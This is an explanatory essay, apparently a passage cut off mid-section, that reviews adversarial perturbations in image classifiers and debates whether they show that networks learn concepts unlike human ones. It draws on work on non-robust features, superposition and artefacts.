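# Non-robust features, texture bias and shortcuts as evidence against humanlike concepts in neural networks

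## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into categories such as "panda" or "school bus". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the sorting rule from a large collection of photographs labelled by people instead of having a programmer write it. The best classifiers are about as accurate as people on ordinary photographs, but they can give absurd answers when someone alters a photograph in certain ways. Researchers have disagreed since 2013 about how to interpret these answers.

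The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which changed the pixels in a photograph of a panda by no more than the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but when it was given to GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, its label changed from "panda" to "gibbon". Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) still use the picture as their standard illustration. Networks tend to make such errors with high confidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues altered small colour photographs, allowing larger changes to the pixels, another network mislabelled 87% of them and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

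Some researchers draw a conclusion about concepts from such cases. A concept, in the sense used from here on, is whatever in a person or a network sorts things into a category and supports inferences about them, and it is humanlike to the degree that it sorts and generalises as people's concepts do. The argument then runs as follows:

1. On ordinary photographs the network and people give the same labels.
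2. On slightly altered photographs, which people label without effort and exactly as before, the network gives labels that no person would give.
3. So whatever sorts images into "panda" inside the network draws its boundary somewhere other than where people draw theirs.
4. So the network did not learn the human category. It learned something that happens to coincide with that category on ordinary photographs.

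Goodfellow and colleagues reached this conclusion early. They wrote that classifiers scoring very well on standard tests "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label", and they compared the result to a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts that looks real to visitors who stay on the expected route.

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben gives a more careful version. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) writes that such attacks would not be possible if networks had learned all and only human concepts. A network that had the human concept of a panda, plus some patterns that people never use, would not meet this condition, and Freiesleben thinks it likely that networks learn both. He also treats having a concept as a matter of degree. For example, a child who can add positive numbers but not negative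 ones has learned addition in part. So the fourth step claims more than the panda picture can establish. The picture shows that something people do not use can decide the network's answer, but the network may also have a humanlike concept.

### Gradients and perturbations

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and in an ordinary 8-bit file each number runs from 0 to 255. The network multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through simple functions. It repeats this over many layers until it has one score for each label.

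At the start of training the weights are arbitrary, and so are the scores. A loss function measures how wrong the scores are for a photograph whose label is known. For example, the loss is high if the network gives "panda" a low probability on a picture of a panda. The training procedure then calculates how slightly increasing each weight would change the loss. These rates of change make up the gradient, and the procedure uses them to move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After many of these adjustments, the network labels most new photographs correctly.

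This procedure does not specify which features of a picture the network should use. A feature is a measurable pattern in the input that a network uses to reach its answer. Freiesleben gives the example of a network that has to tell sweaters from shoes. It could use the outline of the object, or cues that people also use, such as laces. It could also use a fabric texture that really is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or a coincidence in the collected pictures, such as the colour of the background.

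An attacker makes the same calculation about different numbers. The weights now stay fixed, and the question is how the loss would change if each pixel value went up slightly. The answer is the gradient with respect to the image, one slope for every pixel value. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every pixel value by the same small amount, ε (epsilon), in the direction that raises the loss:

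x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* gives a variant that steers the network towards a particular wrong label t by replacing y with t and subtracting the step instead of adding it.

An adversarial perturbation, then, is a small change to an input, found by optimisation, that changes a network's answer though people see no relevant difference. A limit gives "small" an exact meaning:

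‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, with x′ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The expression on the left is the largest change to any one of the m pixel values. The condition on the right keeps every value within the range an image can have, which is 0 to 255 in an 8-bit file (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). Researchers usually rescale that range to run from 0 to 1, so one brightness step equals 1/255. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets each colour value rise or fall by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, and 16/255 allows 16 steps, about 6%.

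The first paper on the subject put the definition the other way round. Instead of fixing the size of the change, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would produce a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where f is the classifier and ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. With an approximate version of this search they took randomly chosen photographs that the classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly, and turned the answer for every picture they displayed into "ostrich".

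An altered image can look different from the original and still have "no relevant difference" from it. In their tests on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues let each pixel change by up to a quarter of its full range (ε = 0.25). People can see that such a digit has been altered, but they can still read it.

Goodfellow and colleagues use simple addition to explain why such a small change is enough. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the products, where m is now the average size of the weights rather than a count of pixels. If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by a single brightness step (1/255 of the range) adds about 590 × m. Moving 590 values across the whole range would add the same amount, but here no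 single value changes noticeably.

Random noise has a much weaker effect, because its changes to different pixels mostly cancel each other out. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of digits that people could hardly read them, and the network still labelled about half correctly. Optimised changes about one sixteenth as strong made it mislabel all of them.

The addition argument applies to the simplest classifiers too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a purely linear one to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on perturbed ones. This complicates the argument about concepts, because if many tiny contributions can add up to a wrong answer in any classifier of this type, the error need not mean that the network has learned a strange category. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the arithmetic explanation and also concluded that concepts were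 missing, but did not say how the two views fit together. A rival explanation, based on later experiments, is that perturbations alter real but fragile patterns called non-robust features.

Another finding suggests the errors are more than quirks of a single training run. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations on one digit classifier and fed the altered digits to others. This raised the other classifiers' error rates to between 2% and 87%, depending on the pair. Some perturbations even fooled networks trained on an entirely separate set of examples. Researchers call it transfer when a perturbation computed on one model also fools a different model.

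### The "alien concepts" post and a reader's question

David Krueger makes a current version of the argument in *Reasons not to trust AI* (2026). The news site Common Dreams lists him as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about the risks of AI. His main concern is what an observer can infer from good behaviour. He writes that passing the bar exam is a stronger sign of fitness to practise law in a person than in an AI system, because we know a good deal about what else tends to be true of people who pass and lack that knowledge about machines. He says AI systems seem to have "alien concepts", and he calls their vulnerability to adversarial inputs a primary piece of evidence for this. He adds that the problem arises even where a system otherwise seems to grasp the concept well.

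The post cites no experiments. Krueger told a commenter that he was writing a post every day and spending an hour or two on each, so it is probably best to read this one as a statement of his position and look elsewhere for a defence of it.

A reader commented that it was unclear whether such failures come from alien concepts or from differences in how people and machines process sensory input. The reader thought the distinction mattered because a sensory difference might be fixable and seemed less likely to lead to misbehaviour in the long run, whereas a mismatch in concepts would be more severe and perhaps impossible to fix. Krueger called this a good point and said he was "not aware of research asking this question as phrased".

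The qualification "as phrased" is fair, since psychologists had been working on closely related questions for years. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a more modest claim that avoids that question. It holds that AI systems are likely to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single domain. One can accept that this pattern exists without taking a view on which concepts underlie it.

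### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) comes closest to the reader's question. Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, borrows a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics. Competence is the knowledge a system has, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" makes a performance error, because they know how to conjugate the verb, whereas one who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks competence in that language.

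Developmental psychologists often rely on the distinction. Babies drop their favourite toys as though they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed infants puppet shows instead, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they had expected the floating objects to fall. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. Even though he didn't need to speak, he learned only some words and short phrases, and never the grammar.

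Firestone wants the same discipline applied to machines, and the panda image is an example of why it is needed. The network receives the exact numbers in the file, while a person sees light from a screen through an eye that is sharp only at the centre of its gaze. Some perturbations are too small to change a single bit on an ordinary display, so the person never sees the altered picture. If a change is invisible to people, that might then be a reason *not* to infer a deep difference in how minds and machines process information. Many classifiers also have to choose from a fixed list of answers, so they can't answer "looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one".

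A defender of similarity can always attribute a difference to some further constraint, which could make the claim impossible to refute. Firestone's way of reducing this problem is to equalise the constraint, or find a task that allows for it, and see whether the difference goes away. He thinks it would remain when the task is to judge whether two simple shapes are the same or different. Nine convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition at the time, were at or near chance on this task. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Poor human eyesight cannot explain why people passed and the networks failed, and neither can the available answers, since both had the same two. The result is old and is weak evidence about current models, but good evidence for a deep difference would need to have this form.

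### Three readings of the same mistake

With that distinction in hand, there are at least three ways to describe what happened to the panda.

The network may have a different concept from the human one. Its category "panda" would then overlap with the human category on ordinary photographs and differ from it on other images. A disagreement between the network and people would be evidence for this if it persisted after researchers matched the inputs and the permitted answers. It would also be evidence if a network learned only from patterns people do not use and still labelled ordinary photographs correctly, or if a network's category included enormous numbers of images that no person would put in it.

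Alternatively, the network may have the human concept but receive different input. If so, when the network is given something like a human eye, the perturbations should either fail or have to be visible to work. Any that still fool the network should begin to influence people's judgments too. Disagreements between people and the network over plainly visible changes count against this explanation, and the smudged but legible digits are already some evidence against it.

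The remaining possibility is that the network has the human concept but gives other cues more weight. Freiesleben comes close to this when he says that the panda's shape ought to overrule a texture in the picture, even if that texture looks very gibbon-like to the classifier. This reading would gain support if a network sorted pictures as people do once the competing cue was missing or uninformative, or started to do so after a modest change in its training pictures. Evidence from inside the network could also help. For Freiesleben, part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept applies and if removing it takes away the network's ability to use the concept. If researchers found such a part for pandas, and it stayed active on the altered photograph while the network answered "gibbon", then the network had the concept but other cues determined its answer.

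There is no sharp line between having a different concept and weighting cues differently. A concept is whatever does the sorting, so a large enough difference in weighting is a difference in concept. The two readings still predict different things. If only the weighting differs, the network already has a humanlike way of sorting pandas, and changing the available cues should reveal it. If the concept differs, changing the cues would not help, and the network would have to learn the human category from scratch. Different failures may also have different explanations, since errors from imperceptible noise might turn out to reflect mostly a difference in input, and errors from background cues mostly a difference in weighting.

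### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The dispute also bears on a broader conjecture, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed under the name of the natural abstraction hypothesis. It says, roughly, that many different learning systems converge on the same concepts, including those people use. It has three parts:

- For most physical systems, a short summary captures nearly everything that matters to the rest of the world. A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but to predict what the machine around it will do one mostly needs the gear's angle of rotation.
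- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- A wide variety of learning systems arrive at approximately the same summaries.

Adversarial perturbations challenge the second and third parts of the hypothesis, but not the first. An image classifier should be an easy case for the hypothesis, because people chose its categories, took its photographs and supplied its labels. If it still comes to depend on patterns that people never use, convergence on human concepts looks far from automatic. Adversarial perturbations also transfer between separately trained networks, so these networks share some of their errors. We would expect this if the networks were converging with one another on something other than what people use, which would support the third part of the hypothesis but count against the second.

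Defenders reply that the hypothesis allows convergence to depend on experience. People who have never encountered snow have no concept of it, but they would recognize it as a distinct kind of thing soon after arriving somewhere cold. A classifier is trained only on still photographs, while people learn from moving scenes and from objects they can handle. On this view, the classifier's odd features result from limited data and should fade as the data improve.

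Greater capability might have the same effect. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago site, says that weak systems may tell dogs from other things by confused means. But it argues that such perceptual concepts probably won't become more alien as systems advance, because in the limit there may be no better way to predict what people call a dog than to use the features people use. It argues that theoretical concepts, such as those of fundamental physics, probably will become more alien, since people themselves keep replacing old ones with more useful ones.

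Freiesleben, however, speculates that even in perception there are probably many more concepts useful for prediction that people do not use than ones that they do. If he is right, improving a model's predictions need not bring its categories closer to human ones, and larger models with more data could go on relying on patterns that no person would recognise.

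## Training experiments that isolate non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained networks to learn only from patterns that people do not use, and the networks still labelled many ordinary photographs correctly. The researchers claim that adversarial perturbations work by altering patterns that really predict the label. On this view, the perturbed panda image contains something typical of gibbons that the network can detect and people cannot.

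### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, which could stand for dogs and cats. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry the animal looks. They rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

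E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

The left side is the feature's value times the label, averaged over all labelled images. It is positive when the feature tends to be high for dogs and low for cats.

A feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has done their worst:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here the attacker looks at each image separately and picks the permitted change δ that hurts the feature most. The averaging comes afterwards.

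A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero in the first test, but its average in the second test is below zero. It indicates the right label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong one. A classifier in this framework computes a weighted sum of features and predicts the label from the sum's sign. Ordinary training sets the weights to predict labels on unaltered images, so it favours useful features whether or not they are robust.

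The framework is loosely based on a model by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in which features that are nearly worthless one at a time are very accurate together. Suppose that an image consists of 10,000 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with mean 0.03 · y and variance 1. Someone who guessed the label from a single measurement would be right about 51% of the time. Now add them all up and divide by 100:

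z = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀₀) / 100

The mean of z is 10,000 × 0.03 / 100 = 3 times the label, and its standard deviation is √10,000 / 100 = 1. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and a classifier that predicts the label from the sign of z is right about 99.87% of the time.

An attacker then shifts every measurement against the label by 0.06, only 6% of its standard deviation. The mean of each measurement becomes −0.03 · y, the mean of z becomes −3 · y, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.13%.

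Goodfellow and colleagues explained the panda example with the same addition of small contributions, but here the contributions carry real information about the label. This case also shows why a network might rely on fragile features rather than sturdy ones. If the image also contained one strong cue that matched the label 95% of the time and that a shift of 0.06 could not overturn, a classifier using only that cue would be safe from the attacker but less accurate on ordinary images than one using the 10,000 weak measurements.

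Real networks show a similar trade-off. Adversarial training means training a network on inputs perturbed to fool it, so that it learns to resist such perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compared an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 94.1% to 87.8%, but raised accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%.

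### Two ways to rebuild a training set

Nobody can simply list the features of a photograph and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used trained networks to decide what a rebuilt picture should contain. To make a training set with mostly robust features, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a network adversarially.
2. They took a photograph x from the training set and recorded g(x), the activity that it produced in the network's last layer before the output.
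3. They took a second photograph at random, regardless of what it showed, and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activity. In symbols, they looked for the image x′ that minimises ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂.
4. They gave the adjusted picture the label of x.

Because the starting picture is random, its own features have no connection with the label. Whatever predicts the label in the finished picture should therefore come from the features that the adversarially trained network uses.

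They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, without training it to resist perturbations. It did well on the original test photographs and also resisted perturbations to some extent. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in the first step, the new network still labeled photographs well but had almost no resistance. So the vulnerability depends at least partly on what the training pictures contain.

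When Crawford and colleagues repeated this experiment on CIFAR-10, the network trained on the robust pictures correctly labelled 84.5% of ordinary test photographs and 42.2% of those perturbed by up to 3/255. An ordinary network correctly labelled 3.7% of the perturbed ones. At 8/255, the first network's accuracy fell to 2.0%, far below the 61.6% of an adversarially trained network. Most of the 8/255 perturbations that fooled the first network also changed the answers of other networks trained the same way. Crawford and colleagues concluded that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, and that the supposedly robust pictures had contained such features all along.

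In the second construction, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target label for each photograph and perturbed the photograph slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label with high confidence. They then added the perturbed image to a new training set with the target as its label. For example, a photograph of a dog, changed imperceptibly until the first network classified it as a cat, was labeled "cat" in the new set. Nearly all of the new labels therefore look wrong to a person. They drew each target at random in one version and fixed it by category in another, so that every dog might be labeled a cat and every cat a deer.

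Finally, they trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into nine broad groups of animals:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
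| Perturbed photographs, targets fixed by category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% and 11%. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10 for the two perturbed sets, so the effect replicates, though less strongly when the targets are fixed.

The fixed-target result is the more surprising of the two, because every visible cue in that training set is paired with the wrong label. A network that learned from shapes and colours would label an ordinary dog "cat", because every dog in its training set had that label, and it would score close to zero. Yet the network trained on this set labelled 43.7% of photographs correctly, without ever having seen a correctly labelled picture. It learned to recognise real cats from perturbations that people cannot see. If those perturbations had been mere quirks of the first network, they should not have helped the second recognise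 cats.

Ilyas and colleagues also use this result to explain why perturbations made for one network often fool others. They trained five network designs on perturbed pictures made with one particular network, ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's perturbations. This is consistent with the networks picking up similar fragile patterns from similar data.

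### Leaks between networks and perturbations without features

In a discussion of the paper in the online journal Distill, Eric Wallace objected that the second network may simply have copied the first. The first network learned from correct labels, and its knowledge could have passed to the second through the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that this transfer is how the experiment works, but replied that only knowledge about non-robust features could have passed between the networks. The philosopher Cameron Buckner reviews the exchange in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020).

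Gabriel Goh looked for faint robust features in the perturbations and found that they could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-target version. They cannot explain the accuracy in the fixed-target version, because the robust features there lead to wrong answers.

Preetum Nakkiran's reply, also in Distill, showed that not all perturbations carry features. He found perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way from different random starting weights. Training on these perturbations teaches a network almost nothing about ordinary photographs. When Crawford and colleagues repeated his experiment, the new networks scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, roughly the same as guessing. Ilyas and colleagues agree that perturbations can have other causes. They claim that useful non-robust features exist and are enough to make networks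 vulnerable.

That leaves open how often ordinary attacks produce each kind of perturbation, which Crawford and colleagues tried to measure. They attacked one network, then showed the original and perturbed pictures to four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If the perturbation changed the four networks' answers about as much as substituting a real picture from the target category would, the researchers counted it as altering features of the data. If the answers barely changed, they called the perturbation an adversarial bug, meaning a flaw specific to the attacked network.

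On CIFAR-10, the mix depended heavily on the size of the perturbation. At 1/255, 64% of successful perturbations changed the other networks' answers less than a tenth as much as a real member of the target category would. The share fell to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The panda's perturbation was close to the smallest of these sizes, but that photograph was much larger and the network was different, so we can't tell from these shares which kind it was.

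The perturbations without features were also fragile. After Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured pictures made by Nakkiran's method, the attacked network returned to the right answer about 86% of the time. With pictures from a standard attack, it kept the wrong answer about 95% of the time. A perturbation that stops working when the picture is cropped is poor evidence of a strange concept, and one that survives is better evidence, because a concept should support the same judgment across many views of a thing.

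A weakness of this measure is that the four other networks shared the attacked network's design and training procedure. A quirk that this design always produces would fool all of them and count as a feature of the data.

### Changing the method of learning

Ilyas and colleagues used only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) added three methods that need no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to recognise two altered copies of one picture as the same. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches. In diffusion modelling, it learns to remove added noise.

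One study used supervised networks to build a set of images with robust features and another with non-robust features. It trained new networks on each set with four methods, then fitted a simple classifier to each network's learned features. It divided the classifier's accuracy by the same method's accuracy with ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, contrastive learning retained 78% of its usual accuracy with robust features and 7% with non-robust ones.

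Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are not "real" features, and compare them to a meaningless mark planted in the training pictures to signal a label. That seems too strong, because a network trained to fill in missing patches gains little from recording a faint pattern that only helps predict labels, even if the pattern is in the photographs. The results do show that the usefulness of these patterns depends on what the network is learning to do.

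These results also weaken the transfer-based argument against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Li and colleagues found that perturbations transferred well between different network designs trained with labels but poorly between learning methods, even when the design stayed the same. Robust features, which tend to make more sense to people, transferred much better between methods. So the features that different kinds of learner share are closer to what the hypothesis predicts.

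### Fragile parts of visible things

Non-robust features may also be less foreign than they look. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many of them respond to small parts of patterns that people use. For example, a network may detect the fine texture of a dog's nose. The texture looks like noise when seen alone, but it is part of the dog and usually appears with the rest of its face. An attacker can alter it without changing anything a person would notice.

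To test this, they trained classifiers on perturbed pictures with wrong labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that the classifiers could learn only non-robust features. They then tested the classifiers on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifiers should have scored no better than chance. With random targets, they scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 24% to 31% on nine groups of animals, where chance is 11%. With fixed targets, which should push scores below chance, they still scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on the animal groups.

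These effects are small, especially on CIFAR-10. Interpreting them also depends on the rebuilt pictures containing only robust features. Later results from Crawford and colleagues cast doubt on this, and any non-robust features left in the test pictures would raise the scores too. The entanglement is plausible, but the experiment doesn't firmly establish it.

Another of their results shows more clearly what ordinary networks learn. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 58% on pictures rebuilt from the features of another ordinary network, but 80% on pictures rebuilt from those of a network with slight adversarial training. So ordinary networks learn some features that withstand small perturbations, and they seem to share these more than their fragile ones. The experiment with wrong labels shows that non-robust features are enough for fairly accurate classification, but not that a network trained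 on ordinary photographs learns nothing else.

### Superposition

Another kind of explanation attributes the fault to how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has units, provided that few of those features are active at once, which researchers call superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's activity. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so any further features have to overlap with the others.

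Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the consequence as an equation. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, then the strength that the network reads off for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is what the network should read, and the sum is interference from other features. On an ordinary picture, most of the aᵢ are zero, so the interference is small. An attacker can increase it by slightly activating many features at once. For example, if fifty features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading for "gibbon".

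This would change the argument about concepts. Each of the stored features could be one that people also use, such as fur, ears or leaves, and the perturbation would contain nothing typical of gibbons. The network would give the wrong answer because it stores features too close together and they interfered with one another. In Firestone's terms, that is closer to a performance failure than to a lack of competence.

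Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, first tested the idea in a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. The network packs features more densely when they are rarely active, so Gorton and Lewis could control the packing by changing how often features occurred. Denser packing generally made the network easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped at one arrangement of features. Adversarial training, in turn, made the packing less dense.

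Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition or measure it directly in a full-sized image classifier, ResNet18, so they instead measured how well a second network, a sparse autoencoder, could break the classifier's activity into separate features. It did this better for adversarially trained classifiers, which suggests that these classifiers contain less superposition. In the classifier's last stage, strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary photographs did. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

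Stevinson and colleagues built an artificial task in which they could calculate the correct answer after any perturbation. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, all 1,000 attacks failed. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. If the input features varied independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. That figure rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement.

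They then narrowed the last layers of image classifiers. An attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 in the CIFAR-10 network with only two dimensions for ten categories. It was 0.16 with ten dimensions, so the overlaps left most of the pattern unexplained when the network had one dimension per category. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a formula for the best attack does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability, and that correlations measured at the final layer do not test the features in earlier layers.

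Any account based on superposition also has to explain the networks that learned from wrong labels. If the perturbations only exploited interference between features in the first network, it is unclear why training on them taught a second network to recognise real cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right, and the transfer results of Stevinson and colleagues make it plausible that two networks would share the interference. But this interpretation of the earlier experiment has not yet been tested. Superposition and non-robust features could also both be involved, since a network might store a real but faint pattern in a way that makes it easy to disturb.

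### Artefacts or patterns that people cannot see

If at least some perturbations do alter patterns that help to predict labels, Buckner points out that those patterns could be artefacts rather than properties of the animals, or even of the photographs. He defines artefacts as systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes a listener. The drop is systematic, even though the horn itself doesn't change. It misleads people who don't understand it, but those who do can use it to work out the train's speed.

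His closest analogy is to approximating a signal that jumps suddenly from one level to another by adding up smooth waves. The sum overshoots just beside the jump, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot helps locate the jump but misleads anyone who wants to know the signal's level at that point. Non-robust features could similarly indicate the right category for most pictures but the wrong one for particular pictures.

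Non-robust features may instead be real patterns that people lack the equipment to see. Many animals, including birds, have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three. Plumage that looks dull to us may stand out strongly to a bird, and the bird is not making a mistake. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) makes a similar claim about medical images, where a predictive pattern that doctors cannot see could be valuable.

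Buckner connects the choice to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about which categories we should trust. Goodman invented the property "grue", which a thing has if it is green before some date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date is grue as well as green, yet nobody would predict that emeralds found later will be blue. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has given us a sense of similarity that picks out properties worth tracking. Non-robust features fall outside that sense by definition, because a perturbation counts as adversarial only if people's judgments stay the same. But Quine also expected mature sciences to stop relying on our untrained sense of similarity, so a feature may be worth using even if people don't find it natural.

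Buckner proposes analysing the same data with many different methods, because a pattern that keeps appearing is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. Results so far are mixed. Non-robust features carry over between network designs, which suggests that they are in the data, but they mostly do not carry over between methods of learning, which suggests that supervised training helps to create them.

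If non-robust features are artefacts, the network's category "panda" partly tracks the network's own processing, and it is fair to call the category mistaken. If they are real patterns, the category differs from ours but still responds to something that goes with pandas. Goodfellow and colleagues, who claim that classifiers miss the "true underlying concepts", would then need to argue that the patterns people use are the true ones.

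Non-robust features can mislead a network even when they are real patterns in the data. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the ordinary networks there without any attacker. Adding a faint gibbon pattern to a photograph of a panda also does not change which animal it shows. A bird with a fourth colour receptor could notice such a pattern and still recognise the panda by its body. Sharper senses might explain why a network detects the pattern, but not why the pattern outweighs everything else in the picture.

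## Measuring how many images a network accepts as a cat

The experiments with rebuilt training sets all begin with photographs. We can also test whether a network's concept of a cat differs from ours by asking which of all possible images the network would call a cat.

In March 2026, three researchers tried to measure how many images a network accepts as a cat. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a category as the set of inputs that the network confidently assigns to that category. They estimate that a typical network's "cat" set extends in thousands of directions, whereas photographs of cats vary in about 20, and they call this gap "exponential misalignment" between machines and people. They also propose that this gap, rather than non-robust features, explains adversarial perturbations, because a "cat" set that spreads through so much of the space of images would pass close to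 every photograph of a dog.

### From random noise to a number of dimensions

A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Nobody can check every image in that space, so the researchers collected a sample of about a million for each category:

1. They drew every colour value at random between 0 and 1, which gives an image of pure noise.
2. As an attacker would, they used the gradient to move the image a small step towards a higher probability for "cat", and clipped any value that left the permitted range.
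3. They repeated this step until the probability passed a threshold.

To turn the sample into a number of dimensions, they used the participation ratio. Suppose that λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the sample along its main perpendicular directions. Then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

If the variances along three directions are 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If they are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

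For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For photographs of a single category it was about 10, and a second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 24. For larger pictures, which have 150,528 colour values, the ratio was over 130,000 for a ResNet-50 network and about 20 for photographs of one category.

The researchers also tested CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions, and found about 135,000 dimensions. CLIP's result for the meaningless caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" was indistinguishable from its result for a real one such as "a photo of a bedroom", and the images sampled for both looked like noise. This fits the claim of misalignment, but it also suggests that the number is a poor measure of what CLIP has learned about bedrooms, since CLIP has learned nothing about the gibberish.

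A set's volume, measured as the number of images we can tell apart, grows exponentially with its dimension. If we could tell apart only two positions along each direction, a 20-dimensional set would hold 2²⁰ images, about a million. A 3,060-dimensional set would hold 2³⁰⁶⁰, a number with 922 digits.

### Why a high-dimensional set can lie close to every image

The researchers explain the link to adversarial perturbations with a toy model, in which the "cat" set is a filled ellipsoid, or stretched ball, with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The image and the ellipsoid's centre are independent random points, with each coordinate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each coordinate has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between the two points has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 in every direction.

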